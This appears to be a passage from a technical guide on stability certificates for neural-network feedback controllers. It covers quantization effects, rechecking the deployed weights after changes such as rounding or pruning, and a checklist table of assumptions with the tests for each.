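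Coarse sensors and fixed-point processors cause larger errors. The goal then becomes what *Quantized control via locational optimization* calls an ultimate bound on the state, rather than convergence to zero. For example, if the doubling plant uses u = −1.5x and a sensor that rounds to multiples of 0.01, the command is wrong by up to 0.0075, and the state ends up within 0.015 of zero.

*Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) warns that a short word length can destabilize the loop. For example, a processor that stores weights in steps of 0.25 rounds a feedback of −1.1x for the doubling plant to −1.0x, and the state stops decaying. *Encrypted control for networked systems* (2020) adds that a fine enough resolution usually preserves stability.

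### Rechecking the final weights

A certificate applies to only one set of weights. Junnarkar and colleagues let training skip projections to save time, but they require one before anyone uses the controller. The same rule should apply after fine-tuning, pruning, quantization or conversion to another file format, because the effect of these changes is hard to guess. For example, rounding to steps of 0.25 changes a weight of c = 1.444 to 1.5, which is still certified on |x| ≤ 1. The same rounding changes a weight at the exact edge, c = 1.3130353, to 1.25, and the true region of attraction shrinks to |x| < 0.89.

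The certificate also depends on the activation function. Small processors often replace tanh with a lookup table. If the table returns zero for |x| < 0.01, the sector bound fails in that band, and the state grows until it leaves the band.

Rechecking takes little computation compared with training. The reviewer loads the deployed file and first tries the old P and Λ, which requires only an eigenvalue computation or a factorization. If they fail, the reviewer solves an SDP with the weights fixed to look for new ones. If that fails too, the reviewer has to project the weights again and repeat the check.

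### Checklist

If any row fails, the certificate gives no assurance until someone repairs the model, the proof or the controller.

| Assumption | Sign of failure | Test before use |
|---|---|---|
| The plant lies in the uncertainty set | V rises where the proof says it must fall, or an unexpected resonance appears | Compare responses in size and phase, find the largest set that the LMI allows, and state the physical assumption that covers untested conditions |
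| Sampling is fast enough | The command flips sign at every sample | Check the discrete-time condition with the exact sampled plant and the longest interval |
| Delays are in the model | An oscillation grows over several swings | Measure the longest time from sensor to motor and include it |
| The actuator can deliver the command | The command stays at its limit while the state moves away | Bound the command over the region, or include the limit in the proof |
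| The equilibrium is correct | The loop settles with an offset | Solve for the equilibrium at extreme parameter values |
| The start lies in the region | Failures follow a restart or a switch from manual control | Evaluate V at the corners of the starting box, with the actual memory values |
| The network has one output | The command depends on the starting guess | Check the strict condition on K₅ and the solver's remaining error |
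| The inequality holds | The largest eigenvalue is close to zero | Require a margin and confirm it with a Cholesky or interval test |
| The recovered weights are accurate | Some weights are very large | Insert them into the original condition |
| Rounding is covered | Single and double precision disagree | Bound the difference over the region and treat it as a disturbance |
| The certificate matches the deployed file | The file is newer than the last check | Repeat every test that depends on the weights, using that file |
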